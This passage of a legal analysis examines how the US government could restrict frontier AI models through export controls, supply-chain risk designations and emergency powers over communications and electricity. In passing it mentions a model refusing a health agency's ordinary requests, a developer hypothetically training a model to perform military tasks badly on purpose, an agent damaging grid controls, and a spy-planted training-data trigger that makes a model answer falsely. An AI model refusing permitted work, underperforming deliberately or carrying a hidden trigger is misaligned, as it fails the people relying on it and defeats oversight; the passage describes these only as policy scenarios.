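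To reach people inside the United States, Lutnick also relied on the regulations' deemed export rule, which treats the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States as an export to that person's country. If a chip company in Texas shows a controlled design to a Canadian engineer in its own office, that counts as an export to Canada.

### Whether using a model is an export

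Customers sent requests to Fable 5 over the internet, and Anthropic's computers processed them and sent back answers. Anthropic did not send customers the models themselves. Whether the order was lawful therefore depends on what, if anything, Anthropic exports when it answers a request. The export could be the model's weights, a particular answer, or access to the running service.

#### Model weights

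*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that a model's weights fit export control law best because they are the technology itself. Anyone who obtains them can run a copy of the model without Anthropic's safeguards. But the weights stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer uses Fable 5, so a control on weights alone would mainly affect the company's foreign employees, some of whom it might have needed to fix the jailbreak.

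The rules are incomplete even for weights. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have put some model weights on the control list. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, which was never enforced. BIS can require a license for an unlisted item, but it must show that the regulations cover the item. Information counts as technology only if it is necessary to develop, produce or use another item, and Mayer Brown notes that Lutnick did not identify the other item.

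#### Particular outputs

An answer from a model might be controlled technology even if the model is not. If Fable 5 gives a user in another country instructions for building a hacking tool that the regulations already cover, Anthropic has arguably exported the information needed to develop that tool. The user clearly received the instructions, so this argument avoids any dispute about whether the user received anything. It also matches the government's concern about cyberattacks.

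Most of the model's answers contain no controlled information. A control on hacking instructions would not normally justify stopping a lawyer in Toronto from using the model to summarize a contract. To defend a complete ban on this basis, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably block the dangerous answers, and the two sides disagreed about whether they could.

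Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* raises two further objections. The first is that Lutnick's order covered the models themselves rather than any type of output. The second is that output does not exist until a user requests it, so before then the user has at most potential access to it, and BIS has said that potential access to technology is not a release.

#### The running service

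The June order depended on treating ordinary use of the service as an export, which is the weakest part of the government's argument. Users see the model's answers but not its weights, design or source code. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that remote use of cloud software is not an export as long as no technology or source code is transferred. Companies relied on those opinions, and BIS still had them on its website in June 2026.

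The government could respond that using an AI model reveals more than using other software, because a developer can send the model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. Anthropic has itself warned that foreign laboratories, including the Chinese developer DeepSeek, have extracted abilities from its models this way. If enough answers let a competitor reproduce much of what a model can do, each answer arguably gives away a little of the technology.

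But the regulations already allow a similar risk with ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, then convert it into object code, which a computer runs. Someone with the object code can sometimes reconstruct the source code, though doing so is slow and difficult. The deemed-export rule covers source code but not object code. If giving a foreign national in the United States a complete working program is not a deemed export, it is hard to see why letting that person send questions to a model should be.

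The object-code exception applies only to releases inside the United States, and sending object code abroad is still an export. For users in other countries, Anthropic would have to rely instead on the BIS opinions about cloud software. The exception might also apply to weights, which resemble object code in that computers can use them but people cannot read them. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, however, access to weights is probably a release of technology.

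Another possible defense for Anthropic was the regulations' exemption for software that is already widely available to the public. This defense looks weaker than the argument about cloud software, because Anthropic gave Fable 5's many users access to a service but kept the underlying model secret.

The government could probably control exports of weights and might be able to control some dangerous outputs, but it had little legal support for controlling all use of a model by foreign nationals. Rozenshtein called the legal framework plausible on its face, but he doubted that remote use was an export, and he wrote before the letter became public. Charlie Bullock, the researcher who had analyzed the Pentagon's threat in February, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground."

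### Why IEEPA would have been a weaker basis

Trump might instead have used IEEPA, the emergency law on foreign-linked transactions. Under IEEPA, unlike export control law, the government would not need to prove that anything was exported. The Treasury Department already uses IEEPA to restrict some cloud services to Russia.

The main obstacle is IEEPA's exemption for "informational materials" such as publications and films, often called the Berman Amendment. A model's answers are mostly text and code, so a company could argue that the exemption protects them. The government would reply that the exemption is for works that already exist, whereas a model produces each answer on request. It could also point out that the exemption excludes some export-controlled material. No court has decided how these arguments apply to AI.

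The president would also need a suitable emergency. The closest one already in force was the 2019 emergency over communications technology, but Trump declared it to keep foreign technology out of American networks. Under his order, officials also identify particular foreign adversaries, which fits poorly with a ban that covers Canadians and Britons. Trump could have declared a new emergency to solve this problem, but the problem with informational materials would have remained.

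Treasury also has no direct equivalent of an is-informed letter. Export control law let Lutnick act against one company within hours, without needing a presidential proclamation.

### What the Remote Access Security Act would add

A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act (H.R. 2683), would remove much of the doubt about the running service. The House passed it by 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). It then went to the Senate Banking Committee. The Senate has a companion bill, S. 3519, and in late June supporters were still urging Congress to pass the measure.

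The U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* would add "remote access" to the activities that the Export Control Reform Act covers. The bill defines this as a foreign person's access to a controlled item through the internet or another network, from somewhere other than the item's location. The commerce secretary would first have to determine that use of the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

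Its supporters mainly wanted to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips they are not allowed to buy. During the debate, recorded in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), the sponsor, Representative Michael Lawler of New York, said that export controls did not apply to remote access. Critics of the June order cite the bill as evidence that Commerce lacked this power. The bill helps show what lawmakers believed, but one chamber's opinion in 2026 does not determine what a 2018 statute means.

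The bill would apply much more broadly than some of its supporters said. Representative Michael Baumgartner of Washington told the House that it concerned people from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China. The text that passed lists no countries and applies to any "foreign person". If a court accepted that an AI model is a controlled item, a future commerce secretary could use the bill to block access from Canada or Britain too.

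The bill would also add few procedural limits. The secretary would have to keep two congressional committees informed about planned regulations on remote access, but would not need their approval. An is-informed letter to one company may not count as a regulation, so the duty to inform might not apply. The bill would have given Lutnick a better legal basis for the June order without requiring him to explain it, limit its length or hear from Anthropic.

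In November 2026, BIS addressed part of the problem through chip controls, without waiting for Congress. Its new rule requires licenses for chips going to foreign data centers that supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and other countries under an American arms embargo, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The rule controls shipments of chips, which are clearly exports, so it does not settle whether using a model is an export.

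### The Legion lawsuit

Anthropic did not challenge the order in court, but its customer Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government in federal court in Washington on June 23. Legion is American, but some of its software developers are Canadians who work from Canada. Legion had built its product around Fable 5 and called the loss "immediate, irreparable, and existential," as The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports.

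Legion argued that Lutnick had exceeded his powers under the Export Control Reform Act and violated IEEPA and the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how agencies make decisions. It asked the court to cancel the order and said it would seek an injunction to suspend it in the meantime. Lutnick lifted the controls a week later, before any ruling, and Legion dropped the case.

The dismissal left the legal questions open, and another case could easily end the same way. A developer has good reason to negotiate with the department that can restore its model rather than sue it. A customer has less to lose by suing, but its case may become moot as soon as the developer reaches a deal.

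### What Congress could require

Congress could keep is-informed letters for urgent cases and attach conditions when they restrict access to an AI model. On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick 12 questions that suggest what those conditions might be. The questions, in *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), cover his evidence, the treatment of comparable models, what opportunity Anthropic had to respond, and the criteria for lifting the order.

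The law could require Commerce to give the company its evidence with the order and to publish a summary within a few days. With written evidence, Anthropic would have known what it needed to fix, and outside experts could have checked whether the jailbreak was as serious as officials believed. Commerce would sometimes have to omit details from the summary, because describing an unrepaired jailbreak would help attackers. It could give the full version to congressional committees in a classified setting.

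Congress could limit how long such an order lasts. Lutnick's was to last "until further notice". A 30-day limit would have made no difference, since he lifted the order after 18 days. Under a 14-day limit, the order would have expired on June 26, the day he partly relaxed it, and he would have needed to justify keeping Fable 5 offline. Congress would also have to restrict renewals, or the department could send the same letter again. If renewal required new evidence that the danger remained, the department could still extend a justified order, so a company could not escape it by waiting.

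A hearing before a withdrawal order would be fairest to the company, but attackers could exploit a real jailbreak while it took place. Holding the hearing within a few days after the order would let the government act first. The person running it should not report to the commerce secretary and would need technical experts to help. In June, those experts could have tested Anthropic's central claim by giving the same tasks to other models. Customers such as Legion, which had no formal way to describe their losses, could have done so at the hearing.

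**Equal treatment of comparable models.** An administration official told Axios that no other model had reached the level of Mythos, while Anthropic argued that other models could do everything Amazon's researchers had made Fable 5 do with a jailbreak. Both statements could be true, because the official was comparing the models' full abilities and Anthropic was comparing only what the jailbreak had revealed. A law requiring equal treatment would have to specify which comparison to use. For a jailbreak, it is more relevant to compare what attackers gain from it with what they could already get elsewhere.

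A strict version of this rule could also prevent useful action. Kimi K2.7, one of the models that reproduced the exploit code in Anthropic's tests, comes from a Chinese developer that publishes its models' weights, so Commerce cannot withdraw it. Congress could instead require the department to test comparable models by the same standard and explain any difference in treatment. This requirement would have made it harder to single out Anthropic over its earlier dispute with the Pentagon. Sacks denied that the dispute was the reason for the order.

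Congress might also require Commerce to consider an order's practical effects. Lutnick's order nominally left Americans free to use Fable 5, but Anthropic had no way to distinguish them from other users. Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy so that it can collect information about users' nationality, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). Under a future order, Americans might therefore have to prove their citizenship or residence to keep using an AI model.

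These conditions would matter even if Congress wrote a separate law for shutting down dangerous AI systems. Unless the same limits applied to is-informed letters, an administration could avoid the new law's procedures by using export controls.

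## Excluding an AI company as a supply-chain risk

Three days after threatening to compel Anthropic to supply Claude, the Pentagon moved to exclude the company as a supply-chain risk. Anthropic challenged the Pentagon in two courts under two statutes, winning in one court and losing in the other.

### How a designation differs from refusing to buy

The government can choose its suppliers much as any customer can. If the Pentagon dislikes a company's terms for selling an AI model, it can let the contract end and buy from a competitor without accusing the company of anything. It can also debar a company for misconduct such as fraud, but the company normally gets notice and a chance to respond.

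A designation is an official finding that the company poses a security risk, which can frighten off its other customers. It also affects contracts between other companies. Suppose an aerospace manufacturer sells the Pentagon a targeting system that uses Claude. Claude would still be in that system if the Pentagon ended its own contract with Anthropic, but a designation lets the Pentagon tell the manufacturer not to use Anthropic as a subcontractor.

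Justice Department lawyers told a California court that one of the Anthropic designations would not stop defense contractors from using Claude for commercial work or work for other agencies, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. Contractors could also use Claude under a general license to write software for a military system, unless the Pentagon separately told them not to.

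### The two statutes

Congress created the older power, now 10 U.S.C. 3252, in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2011. Lawmakers worried that a globalized technology industry left military systems open to attack through their suppliers. Section 3252 defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" into it or otherwise subvert it in order to spy on or disrupt it.

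The newer power, 41 U.S.C. 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Congress had foreign companies in mind, such as the Russian antivirus maker Kaspersky and the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei. But section 4713 refers to a risk from "any person" rather than from an adversary, and it covers attempts to "manipulate" a product as well as to sabotage it.

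| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The defense secretary, for national security systems | The head of any executive agency, for that agency's purchases |
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Required finding | Exclusion is necessary to protect national security, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same |
| Notice to the company | None required | Notice and 30 days to respond, but the agency can act first in urgent cases |
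| Court | A federal district court, though the statute limits review when the government keeps its reasons secret | The federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Result for Anthropic | The court ruled for Anthropic in August 2026 | The court ruled for the Pentagon in September 2026, and Anthropic asked for a rehearing |

Under section 3252, the defense secretary must also tell congressional committees which less intrusive measures the department considered and why they would not work. Pentagon regulations require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence.

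Agencies had barely used these powers before 2026. Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Pentagon’s Anthropic Designation Won’t Survive First Contact with Legal System*, found one publicly reported case and knew of no American company that the government had designated. The case was a 2025 order against Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity company with reported Russian ties, and it covered only contracts with intelligence agencies. Rozenshtein later filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

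### From contract talks to a blacklist

The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of the dispute. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement worth up to $200 million with the company.

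That fall the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude could not yet operate weapons reliably on its own and that surveillance law was written without AI in mind. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

On February 26 Amodei publicly refused the Pentagon's final terms. In a social media post the next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. He also called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". About an hour later Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and that no company doing business with the military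 could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic."

Taken literally, Hegseth's ban would have cut Anthropic off from Amazon and Google, which are Pentagon contractors and provide the computing power for Claude. Endrias and Rozenshtein point out that Congress passed a law when the government wanted comparable restrictions on Huawei. The Justice Department later conceded that no statute authorized the ban on Anthropic.

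The formal findings came after the announcement. On March 2, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic, completed a four-page memo on the risk. Hegseth signed the designation the next day, and Anthropic received notice on March 4. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

Agencies with no military role also acted on Trump's post. The Treasury Department stopped using Claude, and the government's personnel office blocked access to it. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they had doubts about working with it. The company estimated that the restrictions, if they lasted, could cost it several billion dollars in revenue in 2026.

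### Opposite results in two courts

Anthropic sued in Washington and California on March 9 because the two statutes have separate review procedures, as Mayer Brown explained at the time. According to Anthropic's brief in Washington, the case there concerned section 4713 and the California case concerned section 3252. The California case also covered the posts by Trump and Hegseth.

On March 26 Judge Rita Lin of the California court issued a preliminary injunction barring the government from carrying out the two posts and the section 3252 designation. She left the Pentagon free to change suppliers by lawful means. On April 8 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against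 interfering with the military's supply of AI during a war. The Pentagon could therefore keep excluding Anthropic despite losing in California.

The Pentagon reconsidered the section 4713 designation and reaffirmed it in early June, as Miller (2026) reported in *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*. On August 27 Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims and held that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against the company for its speech. On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the section 4713 designation 2–1 in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, Judge Neomi Rao joined it, and Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

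On October 13, Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the panel or the full court. The request was still pending on November 20. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings favoring the executive in three major cases since 2018. The government had also appealed Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Both sides asked that court to wait for the D.C. Circuit's ruling.

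### Lin's reasoning: punishment for speech

A company claiming retaliation must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government can win if it proves that it would have done the same without the speech.

Lin found unusually direct evidence of motive. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric." In his memo, Michael wrote that a "potentially manageable technical and business negotiation" had grown into a national security threat, partly because Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press." The Pentagon had recorded no supply-chain concern about the company before that week. Lin also treated Hegseth's earlier threat to compel the company as evidence that the fear of sabotage was not real.

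The technical case for the designation also weakened during the lawsuit. Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. Anthropic gave unrebutted evidence that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The model does not change by itself, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before using it. The government then argued that Anthropic might tamper with a future version, but conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect.

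The government's best reply was that Anthropic had advocated AI safety in public for years, but the Pentagon acted only after the company refused its contract terms. Lin answered that Anthropic's restrictions on use had existed for two years without causing alarm. She also noted that the government now feared tampering whatever the contract said, so accepting the Pentagon's terms would not have removed the danger. This second answer is less conclusive, because a refusal might have shown officials how strongly Anthropic felt about certain uses. But the government had to prove that the refusal alone would have led to such broad penalties, and it offered little evidence.

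Lin ruled against the section 3252 designation on other grounds too. She read the statute as covering hidden sabotage, not an openly stated contract term. Hegseth's letters to Congress did not discuss less intrusive measures, and Michael, rather than the under secretary for intelligence, had written the risk assessment. Anthropic also had no chance to respond before the penalties took effect, which violated its right to due process.

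Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had no authority to issue his directive, because the company had not shown this clearly enough. Her ruling against the agencies that followed the directive rested on retaliation and due process, so a president could still try to order agencies to drop an AI product for a legitimate reason.

### The D.C. Circuit's reasoning: influence over the next model

The D.C. Circuit's majority held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding that continued use of Claude by the department or its contractors posed a security risk, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts. The best argument for this view is that the next model could pose a risk even though Anthropic cannot alter one the Pentagon has already installed.

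Military users will not keep one version of Claude for long. At the hearing in May, Katsas said it hardly mattered whether the court considered the current model or the next one, because AI would be "totally different" in three months, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Anthropic trains each new model and decides which requests the model should refuse. Tests can miss behavior that appears only in rare situations. A developer with strong moral objections to a military task could therefore train a model to perform it badly, and the Pentagon might not find out until it needed the model for that task.

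An incident in 2025 gives this argument some support, because it shows that a developer's choices can interrupt government work even when nobody intends harm. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's requests. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and nothing suggests that the company acted in bad faith.

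Judges also have good reason to be cautious about overruling a defense secretary's prediction of what a supplier might do, since a mistake could lead to deaths. Joel Thayer, who filed a brief supporting the government, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a critical supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. On the speech claim, the D.C. Circuit concluded that Anthropic was designated because it refused to accept contract terms (Reason, *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree*, 2026).

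This reasoning is too broad because it applies to almost every AI developer. Google and OpenAI also train their next models and decide what those models refuse. If influence over a future model is enough to justify exclusion, the secretary can choose which supplier to exclude, and he is most likely to choose one that has disagreed with him. Anthropic argues in its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, raised a similar concern in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

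Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key points in its reading of the statute when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. At the hearing in May, Henderson had said that she saw no evidence of malice by Anthropic and called the designation "a spectacular overreach."

The two rulings are partly compatible. Anthropic fits "any person" more easily than "an adversary," so a court could uphold the section 4713 designation and still reject the one under section 3252. The rulings conflict on speech because both courts considered the same events but reached opposite conclusions about why the Pentagon acted. Lin's explanation fits the public evidence better. The D.C. Circuit identified a real risk, but the timing of the memo and Michael's email about a deal suggest it was not the main reason for Hegseth's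 decision. If it had been, the Pentagon could have addressed it by declining to install the next model.

### What Congress could change

Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, has proposed an amendment to stop the government from punishing AI companies over disputes like Anthropic's. A rule that only banned retaliation for speech would mostly repeat the First Amendment, and it would not have helped Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, where the majority thought the dispute was about contract terms. To change that result, Congress would have to say that refusing a contract term cannot by itself justify a designation.

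Such a rule would leave the Pentagon free to buy elsewhere. The Pentagon could still designate a company that had refused its terms if it had separate evidence of a security risk. The government would probably object that a refusal is sometimes a useful warning. Congress could let officials treat a refusal as a reason to investigate a supplier, but not as proof of a risk.

The rule would also have to cover informal orders. Trump's post cited neither statute, and agencies began dropping Claude within hours. If Congress amended only sections 3252 and 4713, a president could avoid the new limits by telling agencies to stop using a product. Congress could require any government-wide ban to go through the procedure in the 2018 Act, which gives the company notice and requires separate orders from the defense secretary, the homeland security secretary and the director of national intelligence.

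Congress could make these changes in the pending defense authorization bill for fiscal 2027, since it created the older power in an earlier one.

#### Limiting designations to foreign-controlled suppliers

A simpler reform would allow designations only against suppliers under foreign control. This would match the threats that Congress discussed when it wrote both statutes, and it would probably have protected Anthropic. The law would need to define control clearly, because government investment funds from Singapore, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates own stakes in Anthropic, and an official looking for a reason to exclude the company might otherwise cite those stakes.

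The reform works badly when someone has compromised an American supplier. For example, a foreign intelligence service could recruit an engineer at an American-owned AI developer to plant a hidden trigger in the training data, so that the model gives false answers whenever its input contains a certain phrase. The company's managers, unaware of the sabotage, might dispute the Pentagon's evidence.

Under a foreign-control rule, the Pentagon could not designate this company. It could stop its own use of the model and suspend the company from new contracts while it investigated. But the ordinary limits on subcontracting with a suspended company exempt commercial off-the-shelf products, which might include a standard AI model, so the compromised model could stay in systems that other contractors build. Explaining the suspension to the company might also reveal how American intelligence found the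 engineer, whereas section 3252 lets the government keep its reasons secret.

A test based on conduct would handle this case better. Congress could allow the Pentagon to designate an American company if it has evidence that someone tampered with the product, planned to do so, or was working for a foreign power. The planted trigger would meet that test, but Anthropic's contract terms and public criticism would not. The government never claimed that its own audit of Claude had found tampering.

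Hidden behavior in an AI model can be hard to find, so the Pentagon might have to wait for proof while the danger continued. Congress could reduce that risk by allowing a short exclusion while independent experts test the model. The exclusion would end unless they found evidence of tampering. Under such a rule, Hegseth could have acted on his suspicion of Anthropic in March, but he would have needed more than Michael's memo to keep the exclusion in force through the summer.

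## Emergency control of communications, electricity and data centers

The government might also be able to stop an AI system without giving its developer an order, by cutting off communications or electricity to the data centers where it runs. These buildings full of computers need network cables to reach users and can use as much electricity as a city. Section 706 of the Communications Act gives the president emergency powers over communications. Sections 202(c) and 215A of the Federal Power Act give the energy secretary emergency powers over the electric grid, but Congress wrote them to keep power flowing, so they are poorly suited to cutting it off.

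### Closing or taking over communications

Congress passed section 706 in 1934 and last changed its substance in 1951. The text, in the U.S. Code's *Title 47—Telecommunications § 606*, sets different conditions for radio and for wire.

The president can use the radio power after proclaiming that the country faces war, a threat of war, a disaster, "public peril" or another national emergency. He can then suspend Federal Communications Commission (FCC) rules, close any radio station, or let a government department take it over, for as long as he sees fit. Radio now carries much more than broadcasts. FEMA's *Section 706 of 47 U.S.C. 606, Priority Communications* describes the section as a basis for rules on cellular providers, and satellite internet also travels by radio.

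The president can use the power over wire communication only after proclaiming that the United States is at war or under threat of war. A hurricane or an ordinary national emergency is not enough. The president can then close any "facility or station for wire communication", remove its equipment or put it under government control. This power lasts until six months after the war or threat ends, unless Congress ends it sooner by concurrent resolution. *Chadha* made such resolutions unenforceable, and Congress fixed the problem in the National Emergencies Act but not in this provision.

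JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025) criticizes section 706 for giving the president sweeping power without requiring congressional approval. The criticism is strongest for radio, because the president can invoke the power in almost any emergency. But the statute does not define a "threat of war," and the president decides whether to proclaim one.

Congress added the power over wire communications in January 1942. According to the congressional report on the bill, the president had received authority to take over wire and radio systems in the First World War, but that authority had since ended. President Franklin Roosevelt also directed the FCC's chairman to acquire a national radio network for the government, according to Reason.

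### Whether section 706 covers the internet

The Communications Act defines wire communication as transmission by "wire, cable, or other like connection", along with the facilities and services "incidental to such transmission". Fiber-optic cables easily fit this definition. A president who had proclaimed a threat of war would have a good argument that the Act allows closing the cables that connect a data center to the internet.

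The president's power to close or take over the data center itself is much less clear. An AI data center mostly processes data, and sending the results is a small part of its work. The government would argue that a cloud computing facility is part of the communications system because it receives and forwards messages. But if a network connection made a building a "facility for wire communication", section 706 would cover nearly every office and hospital in the country.

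A court would probably want clearer words from Congress before accepting that. The Supreme Court's 2026 tariff ruling confirmed that the major questions doctrine can apply to emergency statutes too, as Klass and Owen (2026) note in *The President and the Power Grid*.

Members of Congress have tried to limit the president's emergency power over communications. A cybersecurity bill introduced in the Senate in 2011 said that no federal official could shut down the internet. The Unplug the Internet Kill Switch Act, which Senator Rand Paul and Representative Tulsi Gabbard introduced in 2020, would have taken away the president's emergency power to close or seize communications facilities. Neither bill became law.

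Repealing the wire power would remove the danger of a politically motivated shutdown, but the power might be useful if an enemy took control of an American network during a war. Congress could instead keep it for transmission lines and state that it does not cover computers that merely use them. Either change would leave data centers subject to orders about their electricity.

### The electricity powers

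Section 202(c), enacted in 1935, applies during a war, or when the energy secretary determines that an emergency exists because of a sudden rise in demand, a shortage of electricity, fuel or equipment, or "other causes". The secretary can then order temporary connections and the generation, delivery or transmission of electricity, with or without notice or a hearing, according to the U.S. Code's *Title 16—Conservation § 824a*. An order that may conflict with environmental law expires within 90 days, but the secretary can renew it any number of times. Other orders have no fixed time limit, although the measures must be temporary.

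Congress added section 215A in 2015 to deal with solar storms and attacks on the grid. The president must first identify a "grid security emergency" in writing. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 16—Conservation § 824o–1*, the energy secretary can then order the emergency measures he judges necessary to protect or restore the reliability of critical parts of the grid. Each order expires within 15 days, and the president must sign a new finding before each renewal. The president must also promptly tell congressional committees the finding's contents and his reasons for it.

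### The energy emergency and the coal plants

On January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump declared a national energy emergency. He said the country had too little energy and told agencies to use any lawful emergency powers they had. Section 202(c) requires only the energy secretary's own finding, so the declaration did not activate it, but it did show the Energy Department what the president wanted. In February, senators who opposed the declaration forced a vote on ending the emergency and lost, 47–52. In April, Trump separately ordered the Energy Department to speed up its use of 202(c).

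Previous administrations had mostly used section 202(c) for short crises. In Texas in September 2023, for example, the Department of Energy let power plants exceed pollution limits for four hours on each of two days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* (2026). The department's 1981 rules define an emergency as an "unexpected inadequate supply", and when it issued them, the department said that utilities must solve long-term problems themselves.

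In May 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright ordered the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan to stay open, about a week before it was due to close. State regulators and the regional grid operator had approved the closure, and the owner, Consumers Energy, had already arranged replacement power. Klass and Owen found that the department had never before issued a 202(c) order on its own initiative. By October 2026 Wright had used the power to delay the retirement of seven plants in six states.

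AI was part of the reason. In July 2025 the department projected that American electricity demand would grow by 101 gigawatts by 2030, with data centers accounting for about half of the growth. Wright had a serious practical argument for keeping plants open, because a company cannot quickly rebuild one it has dismantled. But section 202(c) was written for emergencies, and a shortage forecast for 2030 gives states and utilities years to respond.

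Michigan, two other states and several environmental groups challenged the first Campbell order. The administration argued at the May 2026 hearing that it alone could decide whether an energy emergency existed, Inside Climate News reported. On September 11, three D.C. Circuit judges rejected that view in *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (2026). Judge Pillard wrote that the department must identify a risk of substantial harm from inadequate supply that requires immediate action by the department "in particular, as opposed to by the states." A planned retirement that state regulators had reviewed did not qualify.

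After the ruling canceled one order, Wright issued a seventh on November 13 to keep Campbell open (Walton 2026, *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant*). Consumers Energy said it had spent more than $300 million keeping the plant running. A group of states led by West Virginia had asked the full court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling restricted the department "at a hard moment for the grid" (Law360, *States Ask DC Circ. To Revisit DOE Coal Plant Order Ruling*). *DC Circuit rejects DOE bid to overturn Campbell coal plant decision* (Howland 2026) reported on December 8 that the court has since rejected the department's own attempt to overturn the decision.

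Another new use of section 202(c) comes closer to controlling data centers. In January 2026 Wright told grid operators that if the grid had too little power, he would order customers to run their backup generators, except those at critical facilities. Seven operators asked for such orders that winter, and Wright issued seven more in the summer. Data centers commonly have backup generators, so an order like this could push a data center off the grid for a few hours, but its computers would keep running.

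### An order to cut off a named data center

Suppose an AI developer rents a large data center in Ohio that takes its power directly from the high-voltage grid, and the government wants to shut it down. The legal basis depends on what the government thinks is wrong.

| Power | What the government must find | Could it cut off this data center? | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 706, wire | War or a threat of war | Probably its network cables; doubtful for the building | Until six months after the war or threat ends |
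| Section 706, radio | War, disaster or another national emergency | Only its wireless or satellite links | No fixed limit |
| Section 202(c) | An electricity emergency that needs federal action | Perhaps, by sending its power elsewhere | 90 days, renewable, if environmental law is affected; otherwise "temporary" |
| Section 215A | An attack or solar storm that endangers the grid | Yes, if that would protect the grid | 15 days, renewable |

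If someone is using an AI model in the data center to break into the grid's control systems, section 215A of the Federal Power Act fits best. The president would have to find that a malicious electronic act is happening or imminent, and that it is seriously disrupting the grid or is about to. The energy secretary could then send an order to any "owner, user, or operator" of critical electric infrastructure. A data center on the high-voltage grid is probably a user, so the secretary could order the company to turn off the computers. Disconnecting the data center from the grid might not be enough, because backup generators can keep it running.

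The word "malicious" might not cover damage that nobody intended. A badly designed AI agent might damage grid controls while carrying out a harmless instruction, and its developer could argue that this was an accident. A judge would probably reject that argument while the damage continued, but Congress could remove the doubt by extending the law to unintended acts.

If a heat wave caused a shortage of electricity, the energy secretary might want the data center's power for homes. Section 202(c) lets him order power delivered but does not mention disconnecting a customer, so he would have to argue that delivering electricity to one place can mean withholding it from another. The department's rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations (1981), apply to organizations that own or operate generation, transmission or distribution facilities, so he would normally address the order to the utility.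 Under the Campbell ruling he would also have to explain why the state, the utility and the grid operator could not deal with the shortage. Grid operators already tell utilities to disconnect customers when supplies run short, so this would be difficult to explain unless they had refused.

The government might believe that the model poses some other danger, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or attack banks. Neither electricity power would fit, because the grid would be working normally, and the network power would require a threat of war. An official could claim an electricity shortage as a pretext, and a court would probably reject that claim, but perhaps not for months. Even a lawful order might achieve little, because the developer could run a copy of the model in another data center.

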